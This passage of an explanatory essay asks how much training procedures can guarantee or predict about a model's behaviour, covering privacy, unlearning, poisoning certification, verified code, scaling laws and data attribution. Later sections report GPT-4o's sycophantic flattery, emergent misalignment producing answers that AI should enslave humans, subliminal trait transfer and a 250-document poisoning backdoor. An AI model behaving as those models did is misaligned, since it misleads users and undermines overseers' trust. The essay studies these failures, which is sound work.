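The set S could contain all the weights with which a model correctly completes "Anna's phone number is". The number ε limits the factor by which one training example can change the probability that training produces weights in S, and δ allows a small additional change. The definition compares probabilities across many possible training runs, so a single file of weights can neither satisfy nor violate it.

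Developers usually achieve this with a private version of gradient descent that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a batch at random, so that every example has the same small chance of being in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C.
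4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and updates the weights as usual.

As a formula, with g for an example's gradient, B for the batch size and σ for the amount of noise, the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/B) × [Σ g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise of typical size σC]

When w = 1 in the one-weight network from the first section, the slope is −16 for the example with x = 2 and answer 6, and −6 for the example with x = 1 and answer 4. With a clipping limit of 5, both slopes become −5, so an unusual example can't move the weight further than an ordinary one. The noise then hides whether either example was in the batch.

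Google used this method for the whole training of VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports noise of 0.61 times the clipping limit on each weight. Over a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 19,000 times the limit. The clipped gradients of 1,000 examples can add up to at most 1,000 times the limit, so they would be almost lost in the noise. The developers therefore used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, and kept the sequences short to make the computation manageable. Each of the 100,000 training steps reveals a little about the data, and a separate calculation adds up how much they reveal in total.

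The result is a guarantee with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Since e² is about 7.4, one sequence can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. Suppose that without a certain web page, one training run in 10,000 would produce a model that completes Anna's phone number. With the page in the data, at most about 7.4 runs in 10,000 would. Similarly, if someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that the page was in the data, no analysis of the weights can justify more than about 88% confidence that it was.

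The guarantee covers every question anyone could ask the model, which no test of the finished model could do. Sinha and colleagues did test the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while all the earlier Gemma models produced some. This result supports the guarantee but can't replace it, because a different prompt might have produced a copy.

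The guarantee applies to one sequence at a time. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies the factor e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees practically nothing. A phone number that appears on many websites has the same weak protection. Developers can also apply the method only to fine-tuning, which takes less compute, but the model may already have memorized private details in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

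Privacy also reduces performance. VaultGemma correctly answers 51.8% of questions on an easy science test, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without the guarantee. On a trivia test, the scores are 11.2% and 39.8%. VaultGemma performs roughly as well as GPT-2, which puts it about five years behind non-private models. In answers about AI, its average score for factual accuracy was 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a private procedure has to keep the model from reliably learning any fact that appears in only one sequence.

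The guarantee also fails if outsiders learn the noise. Anyone with the random seed that generated it and the rest of the data could repeat the training with and without Anna's page and see which version gives the released weights. Repeating a training run to check it requires the seed, so a developer can't let everybody do this and keep the guarantee. They would need an auditor whom the people in the data also trust.

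### Deleting an example

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, but it isn't obvious what this means for a model that has already trained on the data. In exact unlearning, the developer trains a new model from scratch without that data. This takes a lot of compute, so in approximate unlearning the developer adjusts the existing weights to try to get a model statistically close to a retrained one.

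Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong definition of unlearning, because different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose the one-weight network trains on two examples, one where x is 2 and the answer is 6, and one where x is 1 and the answer is 3. The weight ends at 3 with or without the second example. If somebody asks the developer to delete that example, the developer can do nothing and claim to have complied, because the existing model already matches a retrained one.

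Doing nothing is harmless in this case because the second example did not affect the weights. With a large network, an outsider can't tell from the weights whether an example affected them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm. In an audit, a developer can support only the claim that they used a particular algorithm, designed to allow outside scrutiny.

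One such algorithm, SISA, divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. With 20 shards, deleting an example means retraining only one model, and an auditor could repeat just that retraining. The drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Differentially private training also satisfies the approximate definition automatically, though Sosnin and colleagues note that the loss in performance is often excessive if deletion is the only aim.

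*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that nobody can generally audit a definition based on a retrained model, but it addresses part of the question by testing the finished model's outputs for statistical independence instead of comparing the model with a retrained one. It proves that a model that passes this test and stays accurate enough also meets the approximate definition. So it is still debatable whether only the algorithm matters.

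### Guarantees from a short description

The argument from simplicity has its best mathematical support in a theorem about accuracy. If a model has a short description and does well on its training examples, it will probably do almost as well on new examples from the same source:

R ≤ R̂ + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R̂ is the average loss on n independent training examples, R is the expected loss on new ones, and the loss on any example lies between 0 and Δ. L is the length of the model's description in bits. δ is the probability that the bound fails, and is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy.

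The proof starts with a model chosen before seeing any data. The probability that its average loss on n random examples is more than t below its true average is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). But training selects a model from a vast number of candidates, and one of them might have a low loss on the examples by luck. The proof therefore allows each candidate with an L-bit description a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to no more than δ, the total allowed, because only a limited number of models can have short descriptions. Setting e^(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives the bound.

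Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million X-rays, and the model's description is 10,000 bits long. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.059. If the model misreads 3% of the training images, then with 99% confidence it will misread at most 8.9% of new ones. If the description were 4 million bits long, the square root would exceed 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, since an error rate can't be higher than 1.

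The length of the training program can't be used as L in the theorem. The program and the seed determine the weights only for someone who has the training data, and the theorem requires a description that works without that data. Otherwise, a model that had merely memorized the answers would also count as simple. A short training program therefore gives no guarantee of accuracy by itself.

Researchers have instead looked for short descriptions of the finished model. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this work to a 2019 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who reasoned that a model should do well on new data if its description can be shortened without hurting its performance. The best results for language models now come from requential coding, which describes a student network through the choices a teacher makes for it. The tokens of a text depend on one another, so Qiu and colleagues use a version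 of the theorem that allows for this. Its penalty depends mainly on the description's length in bits divided by the number of tokens of real training data.

For a network with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, they certify that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.26, so the typical probability it gives to the right character is at most about 23% lower than in training. They also obtain bounds for networks with up to 1 billion weights. With 20 training tokens per weight, the bounds improve as the networks grow, because the length of the code grows more slowly than the number of weights. For large networks, the bounds are tighter than those from a hypothetical method that stored every weight in 4 bits without losing accuracy.

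These bounds cover only the student network's average loss in predicting the next token, with slightly smoothed probabilities. The exact theorem averages over the contexts in the training data, so it concerns how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token after each of those contexts. It doesn't extend to an unfamiliar kind of request.

A low average loss can also hide rare, severe errors. Suppose that on one token in a million the model gives the right answer a probability of only 1 in 500 million, which is a loss of about 20. This raises the average loss by 0.00002, which is negligible beside a gap of 0.26. In the hospital example, the bound holds only for new X-rays from the same mix of scanners, in which images from the emergency ward still usually show pneumonia. It no longer applies if the hospital moves the scanner to another ward.

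### Limits on the effect of altered data

An attacker who can alter some of the training data may be able to change what a model does. A developer can prove a limit on this by dividing the data into shards, as in SISA, and letting the models vote. Each example is in only one shard, so altering it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k altered examples can't change the outcome as long as

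V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of 2 accounts for the fact that a changed vote can both take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up. If 20 models vote 16 to 4, no five alterations can change the result.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this method to models that write text, where changing one word can change everything after it. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 shards and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with 1 billion weights on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool. The models' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

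Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics chip took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The guarantees were weaker with fewer shards. With 20 copies of a 4-billion-weight model trained on people's preferences between answers, the first token of the answer was safe against one altered example for 92% of requests, but against nine altered examples for only 23%. A run-off vote raised the 23% to 54%.

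All the copies share the same pretraining, so the guarantee covers only alterations to the fine-tuning data. This is a large gap, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents in the pretraining data could compromise models with up to 13 billion weights. To cover pretraining with 500 shards, a developer would have to pretrain 500 models, each on a five-hundredth of the text.

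The voting method also depends on the finished models. Dividing the training data into shards guarantees that one example affects at most one vote, but finding the size of the majority requires running the models on a request.

Sosnin and colleagues use a different method that works with ordinary training. For each weight, it keeps a range that contains every value the weight could have reached under the permitted alterations. For example, in the one-weight network with x = 2, an attacker might be able to change the answer 6 to anything between 5.5 and 6.5. If training starts from w = 1 with η = 0.1, the first step takes the weight to between 2.4 and 2.8. After the second step, the method gives a range from 2.36 to 3.48.

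The true range after two steps is only 2.68 to 3.16. The method overestimates it by combining the lowest weight with the lowest update and the highest weight with the highest update, although no single alteration could produce either combination. These errors build up, so that after ten steps the calculated range is about 178 wide, while the true range is about 0.5 wide. In practice, Sosnin and colleagues found that they often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get useful guarantees, and that more weights made the guarantees weaker.

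They tested the method on small networks, or on larger ones in which they trained only the last layers. In one test, they took a network that sorts images of the retina into normal and abnormal, and fine-tuned its final layer on batches that included 3,000 images of a condition it hadn't been trained on. Even if up to about 600 of those images had wrong labels, the fine-tuned network was guaranteed to be more accurate than the original.

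Exact calculation avoids the overestimate but takes far longer. In a test with 10 weights, 128 examples and one wrong label, it gave ranges whose total width was about 22 times smaller, but it took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses all of training and testing as one optimization problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. So far this works only for small linear models, and each result holds for one seed and one order of the data.

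### Machine-checked training code

All these guarantees assume that the program does what its author intended. Errors in training code are hard to notice, because the network often still learns something and people blame the data or the settings for poor results. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry about errors in protection mechanisms.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, addressed this with Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A small program checks the proofs. Their simple example is the function log(1 + e^x), whose slope is e^x/(1 + e^x). A programmer who writes 1/(1 + e^x) by mistake always gets a plausible number between 0 and 1. In Lean, the programmer cannot complete the proof that the code is correct, because it requires the two formulas to be equal. The false equation left to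 prove also shows the programmer what to correct.

Certigrad, a training system that allows random choices inside the network, comes with a proof that the gradients it calculates, averaged over those choices, equal the true gradient of the expected loss. The proof exposed two mistakes made while writing a short piece of code to speed up the system. Certigrad trained a network on handwritten digits as well as the standard software TensorFlow did, and took only 7% longer per pass through the data. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds, and it also assumes that an outside library multiplies matrices correctly.

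In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) brought the approach to modern architectures, including transformers. They proved that backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, is correct for any supported network whose individual operations have correct derivatives. They also described 32-bit arithmetic in Lean bit by bit and proved that its basic operations round correctly. This arithmetic is much too slow for large networks, since one stage of a test took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. Users can run faster code on graphics chips, but that code is unverified, and its correctness is an explicit assumption in TorchLean.

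AI systems now write proofs about training algorithms too. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes a 7,384-line Lean proof about how quickly one gradient method converges. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes AI agents that, without human help, turn a published algorithm and its proof into a version Lean can check. These proofs concern mathematical models of the algorithms, so somebody still has to show that the code people run matches the model.

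A complete proof is more realistic for a training program as short as microgpt than a line-by-line proof about billions of weights. But it would show only that the program follows the slope of the loss correctly, whatever the network learns from the data.

### What the guarantees have in common

| Method | Guarantee | Where it holds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ | Every dataset and every later use of the model | The noise stays secret |
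| Retraining a shard | The deleted example has no influence on the new model | The examples the developer deleted | The developer really did retrain, and no other shard held a copy |
| Generalization bound | The average loss is below a stated limit, with high probability | New data from the same source | The description doesn't rely on the training data |
| Voting between shards | A limited number of altered examples can't change the answer | The particular request | Nobody altered the shared pretraining data |
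| Ranges of reachable weights | The final weights stay within the calculated ranges | Every permitted alteration of the data | The seed and the order of the data are fixed |
| Verified gradient code | The program calculates the correct gradient | Every network of the supported kind | The arithmetic and the unverified libraries behave as described |

Most of these guarantees exist because developers designed the training procedure to provide them, by adding noise, dividing the data or writing the program in Lean. Ordinary training procedures have none of these features. The guarantees are therefore more a reason to design procedures that people can prove things about than a reason to expect much from examining existing ones.

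Most of these guarantees are also comparisons. They limit how far a model can differ from one the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data, without showing that either model is good. If thousands of X-rays connect one scanner with pneumonia, a model will still learn that connection under private training, because the connection doesn't depend on any single image. Models trained on separate shards will all learn it and vote for it by a large majority. Neither an attacker nor a doctor trying to correct the mistake could then remove it by altering a few images.

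## Can the code and data show how the model will behave?

No guarantee that developers can build into training would let a hospital foresee that its X-ray model will associate a scanner with pneumonia. Developers can still predict some things about a model before they train it, and they predict its loss best.

### Predicting the loss

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers first train a series of small models and fit a curve through the results. The curve for GPT-4 had the form

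L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the small models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used. The exponent b is negative. If it were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11% of the gap between the loss and c. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted this one to models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

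Marin, an open research community, registered an advance forecast of the final loss for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights. The forecast was within 0.2% and took 300 times less computation than the training run, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for a smaller Delphi model. *Meta Models* (2026) later fitted a predictor to 81 smaller runs and used it to predict the losses of seven large Delphi runs from their settings. The predictor's average error was about half that of the Delphi team's forecast.

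These results support the case for examining the training procedure, since they forecast a model's exact loss before it is trained. But the forecasts come from measurements of smaller trained models, not from reading the code, and they hold only while the training recipe stays the same.

Training recipes change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about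 17% a year in the second. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests one possible explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. Whatever the cause, a forecast that extended the old trend into 2026 would have been badly wrong.

### From loss to abilities

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points out that a model's loss doesn't measure whether the model can solve a task, although lower loss and better performance have correlated surprisingly well.

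The code and data don't always show how a model will behave. Models with nearly identical loss can perform substantially differently on tasks, according to research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). A finding cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) helps explain why. Loss corresponds to ability, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The abilities that come with a given loss therefore seem to depend on the data.

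Pretraining loss also leaves out the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

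Test scores are hard to predict directly because small models often score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Suppose a model must get all five steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves 0.2% of the problems. At 60% it solves about 8%, and at 90% about 59%. Its accuracy on each step improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

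van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by helping the small models, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, so the researchers can fit one curve to both help and computation, then read off the score for a large model with no help. They tested this on the largest Delphi model, which solved 25.9% of the problems in a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A version in which a stronger model helped to choose each token came within 3 percentage points of that score, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Over several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

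Researchers disagree about how often ordinary scaling laws work for test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and a trend in one experimental setup didn't guarantee the same trend in another. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks does scale predictably with the training budget. A predictor that learns from past training runs can be more accurate than a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), such a predictor had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve.

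These forecasts will probably keep improving, but each predicts a score on an existing test, so none would have included the hospital's scanner.

### Reading the code of a training run

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a forecaster can learn something from the code. They collected 682 real training runs. For each one, they gave 11 language models the settings, a description, extracts from the code and the first 20% of the run's curve, and asked them to predict the rest. A forecast scored 0 if it was no better than repeating the last known value, and 1 if it was perfect.

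On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and a curve-fitting method without access to the experiment's code or description scored 0.62, so the code added little. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting method scored 0.13. About a third of that advantage came from reading the code and description.

In a separate trial, the researchers made a code change that took effect only after the part of the curve the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, two of the strongest models correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right in only 46% of them. So knowing the code can help a lot in predicting how a familiar kind of change will affect the loss. However, no forecaster, whether a language model or a curve fitter, could reliably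 predict which runs would fail.

### Prediction, intervention and design

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to finished models and too little to how their behavior develops during training. They use the film-making phrase "fix it in post" for the habit of correcting a bad behavior afterwards without asking where it came from. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for words like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's requests, which made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the model's bias.

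They propose measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

1. **Predicting** a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins.
2. **Intervening** during training when a run is heading somewhere undesirable.
3. **Designing** a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties.

They call progress "real but uneven". Researchers routinely predict a model's loss and can now predict its results on some benchmarks. Work on memorization is also fairly advanced. One group predicted, before running any experiments, that a model would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. They found no such effect in their first tests, but later studies with better methods confirmed it. Yet without training a large model, nobody can tell from the dataset and its order which particular sequences it will memorize. Forecasts based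 on partly trained copies of the model are better than those based on smaller, fully trained models, but still not good enough.

Researchers have intervened in training in a few cases. For example, some language models suddenly develop internal structures that follow the grammar of a sentence, and soon afterwards get much better at grammar. Researchers changed when these structures appeared and confirmed that the structures led to the improvement.

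Design has made the least progress. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match US labor statistics. Training on pictures with the same proportions doesn't achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no existing training method does. The developer knows the code, controls the data and has stated the desired behavior exactly, but still can't work out what data to use.

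### When mistakes in the code or reward go unnoticed

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes an early failure. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The reward combined a predicted human rating with a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training now pushed the model toward text that people would rate poorly. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and didn't notice until it had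 finished.

A careful reviewer could have found the reversed sign, and mistakes like this are a good reason to keep training programs short. But the reviewer couldn't have predicted from the code alone what the model would write, because that depended on the instructions to the raters. A proof that the program calculates gradients correctly wouldn't have helped either, since the program was correctly following the gradient of the wrong reward.

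A model can also behave unexpectedly when its code has no bug. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

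Two new reward signals can together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if neither does so alone. Suppose the main reward gives the honest answer 10 points and the flattering one 8, and each new signal adds 1.5 points to the flattering answer. With either signal alone, the honest answer still scores half a point higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores one point higher. A reviewer who checked each signal separately would miss the problem.

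The episode is also evidence against relying on tests of the finished model. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

### Data with unexpected effects

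*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, provides striking evidence that people can't predict a model's behavior from its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it has a security flaw. The data contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. In some, the model said AI should enslave humans.

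| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Secure code | 0% |
| Insecure code, with the flaws unmentioned | about 20% |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | close to 0% |

The model trained on unmentioned flaws had a rate of about 6% on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. A smaller open model showed the same effect less often.

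The last two rows of the table matter most to anyone hoping to inspect the data. The assistant's code was the same in both datasets, and only the users' requests differed. A reader could easily see that one dataset contained bad code, and might expect the model to write more of it. To predict how the model would answer questions about ruling the world, the reader would also need to know what the model would infer from such code about the kind of assistant it should be. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, without having predicted it.

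*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training data that looked harmless but changed a model's behavior. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Neither people nor language models could find the trait by examining the lists.

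The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. A network with one adjustable weight, w, shows why. Suppose it outputs a number equal to w and a score for owls equal to 2w, and w starts at 1. Training the teacher to give owls a score of 3 raises w to 1.5, so its number also becomes 1.5. A student that starts from the same place and learns to copy that number also ends up with w = 1.5, and therefore gives owls a score of 3, though it was never trained on anything about owls. In a network whose owl score was −2w, copying the same number would push the score down. Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, a small enough step of copying the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

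Because of subliminal learning, an examiner sometimes has to consider which model wrote a text. Most of the synthetic text in Olmo 3's training data came from unrelated models, such as Qwen3, so subliminal learning is less of a concern there. A company that trains a new model on text from another version of the same model has more reason to worry.

Someone may also alter data deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 altered documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and the experiments don't show whether more complicated ones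 would need more documents.

### How long it takes to read the data

At 250 words a minute, a person would need 3 billion minutes to read one trillion tokens, or about 5,700 years without a break. Someone who read full-time, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 25,000 years. Olmo 3's pretraining used almost six trillion tokens.

Reading a random sample of the documents works well for finding common problems, but not rare ones. If 1% of the documents are spam, a few hundred documents will almost certainly include some. The 13-billion-weight model in the poisoning experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 250 altered documents are about one in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, a reader would have to get through about 3.1 million documents, which would take 78 years of full-time work, and would also have to recognize that the document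 had been altered.

Software can scan all of the training data, and developers already use it to remove duplicates and low-quality text. It finds what its designers thought to look for, so it works best on known problems. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

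Even a perfect reader would miss some problems, because they aren't in any single document. Every X-ray in the hospital's data may be genuine and correctly diagnosed, and the fault may still lie in how often pneumonia appears in images from one scanner. A statistician could find this by comparing scanners, but would first have to suspect the scanner from among thousands of things that might matter.

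### Tracing a behavior back to its cause

Defenders of examining the training procedure can fairly reply that people explained these cases by going back to the code and data, and that preventing a fault from returning requires knowing its cause. The OpenAI researchers found a reversed sign in their program. Betley and colleagues changed the users' requests, trained again, and learned that the context of the insecure code mattered. OpenAI tentatively attributed the sycophancy episode to reward signals. Tests of the finished model could show that it flattered people, but not that thumbs-up ratings had probably encouraged it.

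But in each case, people looked for the cause only after seeing the behavior. Explaining a known behavior is much easier than predicting an unknown one, because the investigator knows what to look for. Data attribution methods make this search more systematic by connecting a model's behavior to particular training examples. The methods answer different questions, and people often confuse them.

The simplest check is to search the training data for the words in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds and highlights long passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data. But a matching document may not have caused the answer, since the model might have written the same thing without it. The tool also can't find a cause that shares no wording with the answer, such as the lists of numbers in the owl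 experiment.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern neural networks in 2017. In the simplest case, the estimated change in the weights from removing an example is

change ≈ H⁻¹ × (slope of the example's loss)

where H is the curvature of the total loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Suppose the one-weight network from the first section has trained until the total loss on its two examples is as low as possible. One example has x = 2 and the answer 6, and the other has x = 1 and the answer 4. The weight is then 3.2, and the curvature is 10. The slope of the second example's loss at that point is 2 × (3.2 − 4) = −1.6, so removing the example should change the weight by about −0.16, to 3.04. Training again without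 it gives exactly 3. The estimate is close and requires no retraining.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it for large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For small models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the request, while for the largest they tended to share its theme. But researchers don't train large networks until the loss is as low as possible, so the estimate no longer predicts what would happen if someone removed a passage and trained again. It describes roughly how the finished network would shift if the passage now counted for a little more. The calculation also requires the trained weights, so it is partly an examination of the finished model.

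Two further questions concern retraining, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often mix them up. The first is how an example typically affects a model, averaged over many runs with the data in different orders. The second is how the example affected one particular model, given the order of the data in that model's training run. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence. Someone designing a dataset needs the first answer, while someone vouching for a particular model needs the second.

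Researchers measure the accuracy of these methods by removing a random part of the data, training again and comparing the real change with the predicted one. For large networks, the predictions of earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the real changes. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom answered the second question far more accurately by calculating how each example affected every later step of the recorded run. When they removed a small share of the data, the correlation was above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. They tested the method on an image network and on fine-tuning language models with up to about 2 billion weights. The method requires a run that the developer can repeat exactly. It also has to work back through the whole run for each behavior that someone asks about, which would take an enormous amount of computation for the pretraining of a large model.

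Data attribution could help the hospital a great deal, but only after a doctor noticed a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor saw that the model had diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy patient, an engineer could use data attribution to find the training images that contributed most to that diagnosis. If nearly all of them came from the emergency ward's scanner, the cause would be fairly obvious.

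## What does examining the finished model add?

The main reason to examine the finished model is that you can notice its mistakes without knowing how it was trained. A doctor who notices a wrong diagnosis from a model that reads X-rays is already doing this. Any mistake in the code, the data or the hardware that affects a diagnosis has left its effect in the weights, whether or not anybody noticed the mistake at the time. When a reversed sign in OpenAI's code spoiled a version of GPT-2, anyone who read a few of the model's answers would have noticed the problem without knowing about the sign.

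The finished model's weights also contain the effects of influences that nobody can trace. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's training data, but whatever Olmo 3 learned from Qwen3's text is in Olmo 3's weights. The weights also reflect the order in which the units of a chip added their numbers, though nobody knows what that order was.

A fault in the weights can be very hard to find. An examiner can run the model on examples, try to prove statements about its calculations, or try to work out what its parts do.

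### What a number of successful tests can show

The first section left open whether microgpt prints an offensive word less than once in a million names, because the answer depends on its trained weights. Testing can settle the question. If the true rate is p, the probability of generating n names without a single offensive one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each trial has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians call the resulting bound the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, if someone generates 3 million names and none is offensive, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of offensive names is below one in a million. If one name were offensive, they could conclude only that the rate is below about 1.6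 in a million.

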